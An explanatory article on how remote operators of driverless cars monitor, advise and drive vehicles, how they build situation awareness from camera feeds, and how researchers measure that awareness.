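# Situation awareness of remote operators who supervise autonomous vehicles

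## What does a remote operator of a driverless car do?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that an automated driving system (ADS) steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody at the wheel. The ADS consists of cameras, radar, laser scanners, and computers whose software interprets the sensor signals, chooses a path and follows it. Companies now use these vehicles as taxis, shuttles and freight trucks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. People in distant control rooms support these vehicles. U.S. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* and concluded that every company running driverless cars relies on such workers in difficult situations. Broadly, a remote operator is any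 person outside the vehicle who monitors, advises or drives it over a network.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. The levels depend on who performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, controlling speed, and detecting, classifying and responding to whatever is on the road. Up to Level 2, a human driver remains in charge and the system helps. At Level 3, the car drives itself for stretches, but a person in the driver's seat has to take over on request. A Level 4 system performs the whole task without needing such a person, but only within its operational design domain, which might be limited to a mapped district, speeds below a certain maximum, and weather without heavy snow. Level 5 would remove those limits, but Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) noted in *Updating our understanding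 of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that even Waymo's chief executive had called it unachievable.

A Level 4 vehicle also has to respond when its ADS cannot continue the trip because a sensor has failed or the road ahead lies outside its design domain. The ADS then brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. The vehicle may stop on the shoulder of a motorway or in the middle of the lane on a narrow street. Mutzenich and colleagues found that industry specialists disagreed about whether a car should stop in a line of traffic, where it endangers or at least obstructs other people. Someone then has to get the car moving again, and a passenger cannot do this if the car has no steering wheel.

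Many of the situations that an ADS cannot handle seem trivial to a person. The same authors describe a British trial in which an automated car stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke because its software had classified the smoke as a solid object. They also give the hypothetical example of a crowd in the road. A human driver will edge forward if the people are milling about and wait if they have gathered around a casualty, but an ADS may not distinguish the two. These rare and ambiguous events, which engineers call edge cases, are the main reason for keeping a human available.

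### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote monitoring means watching one or more vehicles from a distance to notice problems, without intervening in their driving. A typical task would be to notice on a fleet map that a shuttle has stood still for longer than any stop on its route requires.

In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS continues to drive. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a Waymo car approaches a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and a person tells it which lane the cones close.

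Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time. In Dallas in August 2026, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and a remote operator took control to drive it through the gap. The car touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which cites the news site Electrek's reading of federal crash data.

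Monitoring, assistance and remote driving make different mental demands. A person who monitors has to find the problem, often while also watching vehicles that have none. An assistant has to make a single correct judgement about a problem that the ADS has already flagged. A remote driver has to keep judging and acting until the vehicle is clear, and each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last one. One person may do more than one of these jobs within a minute. Staff in a Texas call centre watched a self-driving trolley in the town of Bryan (monitoring) and authorised it to restart after it had stopped for a pedestrian or an object (assistance).

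Authors label the remote operator's tasks differently, so readers may need to check each paper's definitions. Mutzenich and colleagues, for instance, use "remote assistance" for breakdown and passenger service, "remote management" for fleet oversight and advice to the automated driving system, and "remote control" for driving.

### Situation awareness, and a double-parked van

All three jobs depend on situation awareness, a term from research on people who run complex systems such as military aircraft. The most cited definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception is noticing the things in a scene that matter. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together, given the person's goals. Projection is anticipating what those things will do next.

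Suppose a driverless car has stopped behind a van on a two-way city street. For the remote operator, perception means noticing that the van's hazard lights are flashing, its rear door is open, nobody is in the driver's seat, a car is approaching in the other lane and a cyclist is coming up from behind. Comprehension means concluding from these details that the van is double-parked for a delivery rather than queuing at a red light, so waiting will not help soon, and that passing it means crossing the centre line. Projection means predicting that, in the next few seconds, the oncoming car will reach the gap before the driverless car could leave it, the cyclist will draw level just as the driverless car pulls out, and the courier may step back into the road from behind the open door.

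The levels matter because errors at each one need different fixes. An operator who cannot make out the van's hazard lights may need a better picture. A better picture would not help an operator who sees the lights but still thinks the van is queuing, because that operator has misunderstood what they saw. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* points out that the three levels need not occur in strict order, because people look for data that confirm or contradict the idea they already have. For example, an operator who suspects a delivery will look for the courier.

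A driver who arrives at the van in person has been on that street for a while and has probably seen the van pull up. Endsley's account relies on similar prior exposure, since it treats situation awareness as knowledge that accumulates over a task. Mutzenich and colleagues object that a remote operator "drops in" without this exposure and has to build all three levels of situation awareness from nothing.

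### One request for assistance, step by step

Most of what outsiders know about a request comes from the companies themselves. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox fourteen questions each. Their replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), broadly agree but differ in detail.

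In the van example, the ADS detects a stationary vehicle ahead but cannot confidently predict whether it will move, so it slows or stops the car and sends a request. Motional wrote in its reply that its vehicles first make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and that most exchanges happen while they are stationary or moving very slowly. A Waymo car may keep driving while the request is open, and may send one even when the ADS could confidently proceed.

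The request includes pictures from the vehicle and a question, which in this case might be whether the van is parked. Software assigns the request to a free operator, who at Waymo must have a certificate for that type of request.

The operator first connects to the car and looks at its surroundings. Waymo's staff have live video from the exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected around the car. Rewinding is probably very useful to an operator who has just connected, since the recording may show the courier climbing out of the van half a minute earlier. Zoox calls its operators tacticians and gives them sound as well as video. It also shows them the ADS's planned actions.

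A remote operator's response to a car's request for help can be simple or detailed. Waymo says its operators can indicate that a lane is closed, request that the car use a particular lane, or propose a path for it. At Motional, the automated driving system sends its own plan with the request. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in succession to get past a blocked pick-up area.

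The ADS then compares the answer with its current sensor data and accepts, delays or rejects it. Waymo referred the senator to a video in which one of its cars held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the operator suggested that it rejoin the road, and the car did so.

The operator then returns to the pool to wait for the next vehicle. Waymo says a request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person replies. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's operators cannot solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

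The ADS's check of the remote operator's answer is an important safeguard. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would disregard dangerous advice. His office contrasted this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information.

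There is also reason in principle to doubt that the check can catch every error. The ADS can reject a path because a cyclist has just appeared in it, but it is much less able to reject advice about an object it failed to classify. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant who tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS has detected an object there. Acting on that advice may mean ignoring the object, and it may take the vehicle outside its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. According to the paper, the assistant must in such cases keep watching until the manoeuvre is over.

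### What each company lets its operators do

Waymo confines its operators almost entirely to assistance. *Advice, not control* (2026), which Waymo published the day it replied to the senator, states that operators do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles, and that they answer specific requests with advice the ADS can use or reject. This arrangement depends on the ADS detecting that it needs help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in early 2026 as showing the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

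Aurora and May Mobility design their systems so that remote staff cannot drive the vehicles. Aurora's trucks accept no remote commands to the steering, brakes or accelerator, and its specialists supply only information and advice, as a dispatcher does for a human trucker. May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, which may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. They have no access to the systems that control speed, braking, steering or path. Motional and Nuro describe a similar division of labour.

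Zoox is harder to classify. In the company's reply, its general counsel wrote that its tacticians monitor the fleet, but also, in the same paragraph, that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Both can be true if the tacticians monitor the state of the fleet and the ADS alone monitors the road in front of each car, but this is unclear from the letter.

Tesla gives its remote operators more control than the other companies do. According to Tesla's reply of 26 March, they act only when the ADS or a rider requests help, and they cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Once connected, they may give advice, change the vehicle's path or issue single commands, such as a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a system reboot. They may drive the vehicle only when everything else has failed. Tesla wrote that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less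 and can then drive at no more than 10 mph, but elsewhere in the letter it wrote that direct input can begin only from a standstill. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained operator could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo says nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026.

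A May Mobility agent who misreads the scene around our van can therefore give bad advice, which the ADS may or may not filter out. A Tesla operator who starts with the same misreading may, some minutes later, be relying on it to steer past the van.

Companies do not disclose how often remote operators assist their vehicles. Markey asked seven companies for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which human input altered the vehicle's driving plan. His office reported that all seven declined to answer. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies do not count sessions in a standard way. Waymo called its numbers a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Tesla did not address the question in its letter, and in September 2026 UA.News still described its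 rate of remote intervention as undisclosed.

May Mobility's objection has some merit, because a raw count of requests would exaggerate an ADS's dependence on people if the ADS settles most of them before a person replies. That is a reason to publish the second figure the senator wanted, the share of sessions that changed what the vehicle did, but nobody published that either. Motional came closest, reporting that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. Those percentages show that the kind of help changed, but not how often operators provide it. The missing rate matters to anyone who studies operators, because handling a request every two minutes poses different problems from handling two in a shift.

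### Where advice ends and driving begins

The companies rely heavily on the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, but specialists disagree about where one ends and the other begins. SAE J3016 describes remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human provides, in response to an event, to help a driverless vehicle continue its trip. It describes remote driving as the real-time performance of "part or all" of the dynamic driving task. That task includes recognising and classifying objects, so it is debatable whether an operator who only identifies an object for the vehicle is assisting it or driving it.

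Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an operator who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task, and so fills a driving role even without a pedal or a wheel. On this view, one could say that the car drops from Level 4 to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds the exchange lasts, then returns to Level 4. Waymo says the operator's answer is just one more input, but this doesn't persuade Koopman, who replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades.

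Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. They divide the work of the ADS into three stages: sense, plan and act. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses the input only to sense or plan, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator's equipment doesn't affect this classification. For example, an operator who turns a steering wheel merely to show the ADS that a dark patch on the road is a shadow it can drive straight over is still assisting.

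Koopman's traffic light example counts as assistance under this test because the operator supplies the colour at the sensing stage. An engineer can apply the test to a system's architecture without guessing at anyone's intentions, but it leaves some cases open. Waymo's 2 mph prompt could be classified either way, depending on whether the command passes through the car's own planning, which the company's letter does not specify. The test also does not account for how much harm a wrong answer can do. An operator who advises the car to wait a little longer behind a van and one whose mistake can send it through a red light both count as assistants. Koopman's concern is responsibility for answers like the one about the light, and classifying the operator by software stage does not resolve it. Whatever the classification, the operator needs to be as accurate about the light at that instant as a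 driver would.

The German group also does not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that watching is only effective if the person knows what to detect or react to, so they treat it as part of assistance and of driving. This is a reasonable way to sort interactions between a person and a vehicle, but it is less convenient for studying attention, because an operator can spend a long time watching vehicles without ever having to assist or drive them.

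## How does an operator come to understand a scene from afar?

A driver who reaches a double-parked van has been watching the street all along, so each glance only has to update what the driver already knows. An operator who connects after the car has stopped has to work out the scene from scratch, and may have spent the previous minute on a different car in another city.

How much the operator has to catch up on depends on the job. Someone who monitors a fleet may already know from the map where the car is and how long it has stood there. A remote assistant needs to understand enough to answer one question, such as whether the van is parked. A remote driver needs to know nearly everything an ordinary driver would, and has to keep that knowledge current. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts set out the steps of remote driving and had the operator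 keep watching the car after handing it back, until the operator and car disconnected.

### What the operator has to recover

The operator needs to know where the vehicle is and which way it faces. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) adds the country's traffic rules, the current speed limit and the state of the traffic lights, most of which a local driver would already know or have just seen. Operators can also lose track of which way they are looking. In their review of remote operation, Mutzenich and colleagues describe an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned the robot's camera aside for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. He mistook the view 90 degrees to the left for the view ahead and drove the robot into the crowd.

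The ADS may report why it stopped, but the report can be vague or wrong. "Sensor failure" names a definite fault, whereas "perception error" leaves the operator to find out what caused the error. The British trial car that stopped for exhaust smoke would presumably have reported an obstacle, and an operator who believed that report would have misunderstood the street from the start.

The operator also needs to know about relevant people around the car, including those beside and behind it. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) ties relevance to the operator's goal, so a pedestrian crossing the car's lane matters to an operator who wants the car to continue along it. The cyclist behind our van matters little while the car waits, but becomes critical once the operator considers pulling out.

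A still picture does not show what happened just before the operator connected. A van in the picture may have stopped ten seconds ago or an hour ago. Mutzenich and colleagues' review suggests showing a short video summary of the preceding seconds, but leaves open whether this would help more than current images, since that would depend on the case. The scene also keeps changing while the operator watches the recording, so a cyclist may have drawn level with the vehicle by the time it ends.

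Finally, the operator has to know what the ADS is going to do, a need that has no equivalent in ordinary driving. An operator may fully understand the street and still be surprised when the car sets off. A remote driver also needs to know when the ADS can drive again, and one expert in the 2025 interface study insisted that the vehicle must announce this.

### Why remote awareness may be poorer and slower to form

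Mutzenich and colleagues argue in their review that remote operators will usually have poorer awareness than drivers in the car and take longer to reach it. Endsley's account of situation awareness assumes a person who gets feedback from the immediate environment. The remote operator's immediate environment is an office, and they perceive the street through indirect cues, with less depth, motion and sound than a driver gets. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* makes the same point about delayed and mediated views, and cites a 2001 study in which remote observers who relied on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

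A remote operator may know some things about a scene that a driver would not. The vehicle's sensors may show the operator something that a driver would overlook or could not see, and other vehicles in the fleet may have reported a closed road ahead. The operator could therefore have a worse sense of the car's speed than a driver but know more about what is behind it.

The argument that remote operators take longer to form awareness rests on experiments with drivers of Level 3 cars. One study that the review cites found average response times of around 3 seconds on real roads. Another found that people who had been playing on a tablet needed 5 to 8 seconds to take back control. These drivers were still in the car, where they probably kept some sense of the traffic. According to the review, a remote operator lacks even that and so will need longer.

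This inference is reasonable, but takeover times are an awkward basis for it because they measure when a driver acts, and a driver may act before understanding the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, note that drivers in urgent simulator scenarios may grab the wheel or brake after about a second, but doubt that this is long enough to become aware of the traffic.

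### What people describe when they watch a road on video

*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate experiment on what people take from road video when nobody tells them what to look for. The researchers recruited ten British drivers online. They had filmed a 32-minute drive from Egham, west of London, and cut eight clips from it, two each from motorways, A roads, country roads and residential streets. They removed the sound because some participants' computers might not have played it.

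Each participant watched all eight clips in random order. Four of the clips included the view from a rear camera in the top left corner. Participants imagined that they were driving, and after each clip they said aloud what was happening and then what would happen next. Ten other people had given thin and sometimes irrelevant answers in a pilot, so the researchers played participants an example clip with example answers before the study clips.

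The answers came to more than 8,000 words. The researchers divided them into small items, so that a description of a young woman swinging a bag became separate items for her age, her sex and what she was doing. They then grouped the items into categories drawn from the transcripts instead of starting from Endsley's three levels. The table gives each category's rounded share of the items.

| Question | What participants described | Share of items |
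|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The road: its type, layout, signs and surroundings | 30% |
| | Manoeuvres by their own car or other vehicles | 23% |
| | Their own car's position, direction, speed and decisions | 21% |
| | Other vehicles | 21% |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% |
| | Precautions against hazards | 1% |
| What will happen next? | Their own car's next actions | 43% |
| | Other road users' next actions | 25% |
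| | Possible hazards, or their absence | 19% |
| | Changes in the road ahead | 13% |

One clip from a residential area followed a courier's van, and all ten participants mentioned it. Some concluded that the van would stop often because its driver was looking for an address. Our operator needs this kind of reasoning behind the double-parked van, but it was rare. Descriptive details such as make, model and colour accounted for 55 per cent of the items about other vehicles, and explanations of another driver's behaviour for 3 per cent. People may think about intentions more than they talk about them.

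Participants differed a great deal in what they reported. One reported 90 per cent less than another, although part of this gap may reflect how they speak. A minority did not mention an abandoned refuse lorry on the verge, even though its driver could have been walking on the road further along. Each participant's habits were stable, so someone who noted the colours of vehicles in one clip tended to do so in the others.

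People also filled gaps with what they expected. One man said he had indicated before passing a parked vehicle, though the video could not have shown this. A woman who saw an ambulance predicted an accident ahead, but there was none. Such expectations help an operator make sense of a scene quickly, but they can also lead the operator to report things that never happened.

The rear view made no clear difference to the descriptions. One participant said she had probably looked at it only when the car was waiting behind a parked vehicle, to see how many drivers were queuing behind her. Mutzenich and colleagues suggest that the lack of a rear view might have mattered more if participants had needed to act.

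Participants often included predictions in their answers about the present. One described a bend and added that she would slow down because she could not see round it. The researchers take this as support for the view that the levels of situation awareness need not come in strict order, and Endsley herself has rejected a strict separation. The transcripts are only moderate evidence for this, since participants spoke after the clip had ended, and people who retell an event tend to mix what happened with what they expected.

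The study has considerable limits as a guide to remote operation. Its ten participants were ordinary drivers who watched small, low-resolution pictures, and the route had no roadworks, a common reason for a driverless car to need help. Few clips contained pedestrians, which largely explains why pedestrians made up a small share of the items. The item counts exclude false statements, so the percentages show what people talked about, not how accurate they were. Participants had also watched the car approach each scene, whereas many operators connect only after the car has stopped.

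### How long it takes to grasp a traffic scene

The most detailed timings come from research on drivers. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The viewer's car drove in the middle lane at about 100 km/h among four or six others. After each clip, participants placed cars on a plan of the road to reproduce the final moment, and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

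Participants noticed the cars well before they could judge the cars' speeds. Errors about which lane each car was in fell as viewing time increased from 1 to 3 seconds, then levelled off. The number of cars participants placed became no more accurate after about 7 seconds, while the cars' positions along the road became more accurate until about 12 seconds. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest viewing time in the experiment. The researchers' explanation is that viewers have to infer speed from change, so they must find the cars before they can follow them. Eye tracking fits this account, because participants at first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, and later looked mostly at the road.

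How much time an operator needs depends on which of the three kinds of remote work they are doing. An assistant who only has to identify a stationary van may need very few seconds. A remote driver who wants to pass it has to judge how fast the oncoming car is approaching, which was the judgement that took longest in the experiment. The motorway scene was also simple. Every car kept its lane and speed, there were no pedestrians, and nobody had to work out what another driver meant to do.

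In their review, Mutzenich and colleagues also mention a figure of around 12 seconds before people feel safe enough to take over driving. Lu and colleagues explain that this figure came from their pilot study, in which seven people pressed the space bar when they thought they had seen enough. It reflects the confidence of a very small group, so it should carry little weight.

An operator may not need a complete picture of the scene to make the right decision. In the 2020 experiment, 32 students watched similar clips, in some of which the car ahead braked to a standstill. They chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. After watching for 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. Extra time barely improved their decisions about the hazard, probably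 because the cars that blocked an escape became apparent only near the end of the clip.

Some participants made the correct decision but did not later report the car that made it correct. In the clips where another car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, participants correctly steered right 90 times, but in 31 per cent of those cases they did not afterwards place a nearby car on the left. They may have seen the car and forgotten it, or they may have been lucky. Participants who misjudged speeds tended to make worse decisions, whereas errors in the number of cars had almost no relation to decisions. For a remote driver, estimating the speed of the important vehicles well may therefore matter more than counting every vehicle in view.

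A hazard ahead also narrowed people's attention when they had only one second to look. At the end of the one-second clips, 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent if there was none. An operator who connects in a hurry could similarly miss a cyclist behind the vehicle.

Anticipating a danger that has not yet appeared also takes time. The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds between taking back control and the appearance of a latent hazard, and compared them with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues' 2017 paper, the drivers who took back control needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along.

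Timings for remote operators are much scarcer. Mutzenich and colleagues' review cites field trials by Scholtz and colleagues with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Operators took around 29 seconds to gain situation awareness when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too bumpy for its route. When it asked for help without giving a cause, they took 162 seconds on average, more than five times as long, because they had to find the cause themselves. This difference is more informative than the absolute times, which may not transfer to a modern robotaxi because the vehicles and interfaces were quite different.

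Waymo says its staff answer requests in seconds, which is compatible with this result because an operator who is asked a specific question about one object has much less to find out. But a fast answer does not show that the operator noticed everything that might make that answer dangerous.

### Freezing the scene and asking questions

Researchers in these experiments had to decide what would count as awareness. The best-known method of measuring it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. The researcher stops the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data. The task in which participants rebuilt the motorway closely resembles this method. Under Endsley's requirements, as set out by Linkov and Vanžura, each question must be clear, concern something relevant to the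 operator's awareness, and have an answer that is plainly right or wrong. The method detects differences between conditions better if the researcher stops the simulation at random times.

Suppose a remote driver in a simulator has taken over a car that is waiting to turn left at a crossroads, in a country where traffic keeps to the right. Cones cover part of the side street. An oncoming bus is 50 metres away at 30 mph, so it will reach the junction in about four seconds, while the car needs about six seconds to turn. Fifteen seconds after the operator connects, the simulator freezes. A suitable set of questions might be:

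| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the traffic light facing the car? | Green | Perception |
| Is there a cyclist within ten metres of the car? | Yes, behind it on the right | Perception |
| Is any vehicle approaching from the right? | No | Perception |
| Does the road slope where the car is standing? | Yes, downhill | Perception |
| Why did the ADS ask for help? | Cones block part of the side street | Comprehension |
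| Who has priority, the car or the bus? | The bus | Comprehension |
| If the car turned now, would it clear the bus's lane before the bus arrived? | No | Projection |
| A pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb of the side street. Where will they be in three seconds? | Still on the crossing | Projection |

The question about the slope follows Linkov and Vanžura's suggestion to ask remote drivers about things that a driver in the car would feel. They also propose questions about speed, the position of the wheels and the quality of the transmission. The pattern of errors can suggest the cause. For example, an operator who remembers the bus but thinks there is time to turn has probably misjudged its speed.

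SAGAT has the advantage of comparing what the operator believes with what is true, but it also relies on memory, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 study. Linkov and Vanžura describe a study in which experienced drivers answered better than novices when the screen went black, but not when the last picture stayed visible. Operators therefore lose marks on SAGAT for not remembering information they could recover with one glance.

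Mutzenich and colleagues object in their video study that fixed questions measure only what the researcher thought to ask about. A person who has correctly noticed that there is no danger may get no credit for it. The question about traffic from the right partly solves this, but a researcher cannot ask about everything that might be absent. Some critics also say that the freezes disturb the task, although Endsley's review of studies on this found no harm to performance.

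### Other ways to measure awareness

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the scene running while the researcher asks questions. At our crossroads, the researcher might ask over a headset whether the oncoming vehicle is a bus or a lorry. The operator can look at the screen before answering, so the result depends less on memory, and knowing where to look counts towards it. But the question may draw attention to a bus the operator would otherwise have missed, and listening and answering take effort away from the driving. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* warns that both SAGAT and SPAM can be intrusive.

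Asking operators how aware they feel is simpler. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this with rating scales, usually after the task, when people may have forgotten details. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), people in a simulated Level 3 car rated their awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds during the drive. This relies less on memory, but many remote requests would begin and end between two ratings.

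A more fundamental problem with self-ratings is that people do not know what they have missed. Endsley found that self-ratings do not correlate with objective measures such as SAGAT, and concluded that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness. Similarly, participants in the 2017 motorway experiment who found the task difficult or felt short of time did not perform significantly worse. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside an objective test, because together they can identify operators who are confident but wrong, which is especially dangerous.

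Expert observers can rate an operator's behaviour on a prepared scale without interrupting the work. They might record whether a remote driver checked behind the car before pulling out. But they cannot see what the operator is thinking, and an operator who waits because a cyclist is approaching looks much like one who waits out of confusion. Counts of cones hit or episodes of harsh braking have a similar weakness, since an operator may avoid a collision without noticing the danger.

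Eye tracking suits a control room because the operator sits in front of fixed screens. It can show that a remote driver keeps checking the speedometer, perhaps because they can no longer feel how fast the vehicle is moving. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes following awareness in real time by measuring fixations per second, which is how often the eyes settle on something. But people can look at something without understanding it. The tracker may record that an operator looked at the double-parked van for two seconds, but not whether the operator thought it was making a delivery or waiting in a queue. In the 2017 experiment, eye movements did not correlate significantly with how well individual participants reproduced the scene.

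On public roads, these differences determine which methods researchers can use. Other traffic, and possibly the vehicle itself, keeps moving when a researcher blanks the operator's screens. If a remote driver spent 20 seconds answering questions while the car continued at 10 mph, it would travel about 90 metres with nobody watching. An assistant's car might be stationary, but a pause would delay the answer and hide the cyclist's arrival. Linkov and Vanžura therefore restrict methods with probes and interruptions to closed circuits without real traffic, and recommend eye tracking and observer ratings for public roads. Researchers could also save the video of a real request and freeze it later for a different operator, who would face the real scene but not the pressure of a waiting car.

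## What is lost when the road is seen on a screen?

A vehicle's cameras and microphones transmit only part of what a driver in the car would see and hear, and usually nothing of what that driver would feel. The remote driver at the crossroads might therefore locate the bus and the cyclist correctly but not know that the car is stopped on a downhill slope.

A blind spot between two cameras matters little to someone who monitors trucks on a map. But it could lead a remote assistant to approve an unsafe path, or a remote driver to hit something the cameras don't show.

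### What the cameras leave out

A driver sees nearly 180 degrees at once, and most of the rest by turning their head. A remote operator sees only what the cameras cover. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) used three cameras on a car-sized electric vehicle, each covering about 84 degrees. Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which operators recognised objects from further away when they had more cameras, but warn that blind spots may remain between the cameras.

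The operator also sees less detail on a screen. The pictures in Kuczma and colleagues' test were 960 pixels wide, or roughly 10 pixels per degree, while a person with normal eyesight can make out about 60. At 50 metres, a hazard light 10 centimetres wide would cover about one pixel, so an operator approaching our double-parked van might not see the light flash until the car was much closer.

Sharper cameras help, but they produce more data. Even one of these modest cameras would generate about 200 megabits of raw video per second at 15 pictures per second. Software compresses the video by discarding fine detail and storing each picture mainly as changes from the last one. This tends to blur low-contrast objects, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat beside a hedge. Glare and darkness make the picture worse, and a camera may need a moment to adjust when the car leaves a tunnel.

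Camera height also changes the view. Kuczma and colleagues mounted their cameras only 0.6 metres above the ground, roughly half the height of a car driver's eyes, because they had positioned the sensors for automated driving. A parked car can hide a child from a low camera when a driver would see the child's head over the bonnet. A roof camera lets the operator see over more obstacles, but the vehicle's own body may hide the road next to it.

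Software can join pictures from several cameras into one wide view, but the cameras sit in different places and capture a nearby object from different angles. No single join lines up both near and far objects. A cyclist who crosses the seam between two pictures may appear twice, or with part of a wheel missing.

### Why speed and distance are hard to judge on video

In a car, each eye gets a slightly different view of nearby objects, and moving the head shifts them against the background. Both effects help a driver judge depth. An ordinary monitor shows both eyes the same picture, which doesn't change when the operator's head moves. The operator has to rely on other cues, such as the known size of a car or where its wheels meet the road.

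Operators who use an object's known size to judge its distance can be misled if the screen changes the scale. If a picture that covers 84 degrees of the street fills only 42 degrees of the operator's view, objects near the middle look less than half their natural size. A pedestrian 20 metres away then looks as small as one about 47 metres away would to a driver. Operators can probably get used to this, but may have to adjust again on a different station.

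The arrival time of an oncoming bus should in theory be easier to judge. People can estimate it from how quickly the bus's image grows relative to its size, and shrinking the picture barely affects that ratio. But the growth is hard to notice. With the cameras described above, a bus approaching a stationary car at 30 mph from 100 metres away would widen by about one pixel in the first half second.

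People judge their own speed partly from how fast the road appears to move past them. This movement is fastest close to the vehicle and at the sides, so a narrow picture cuts off much of it and the car can seem slower than it is. A low camera can make the car seem faster. At a given angle below the horizon, the road moves through the picture at a rate proportional to speed divided by camera height, so halving the height doubles the rate. Whether an operator overestimates or underestimates speed may therefore depend on the camera's height and the width of the picture.

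On real roads, these errors show up in braking. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas. Eleven of the 19 remote drivers they surveyed found braking challenging, and the difficulties they described came from limited physical feedback and from judging distance and speed. The researchers also examined 558 episodes of harsh braking in about 2,600 km. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they nearly always braked sharply to a standstill.

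Hans works for Vay. The study did not compare the remote drivers' braking with the same people's braking from inside the car, so it cannot show how much of the harsh braking came from the screen. It does suggest that people learn to compensate. One experienced driver described lifting off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary. Safety drivers in the cars intervened 183 times over roughly 14,300 km of training by 25 remote drivers, and the rate fell steeply over each trainee's first 400 km. Some of that fall could also reflect who remained in the data. The study followed trainees up to 800 km, but not all of them got that far, since 25 people would then have covered 20,000 km.

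### What the operator cannot hear or feel

Sound warns a driver of things outside the field of view, such as a siren or a motorcycle alongside, and Linkov and Vanžura note that a change in engine noise may reveal a fault. Vay sends street sounds to its drivers' headphones. A single microphone can convey a siren but not its direction, and a remote driver needs the direction to know where to pull over. Linkov and Vanžura also cite work in which suitable artificial sounds improved operators' situation awareness.

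A driver in the car feels how hard it is braking or cornering through the inner ear and the pressure of the seat. A remote driver has to infer this from the picture. Vay displays the forces on the screen, but this gives the driver another thing to watch.

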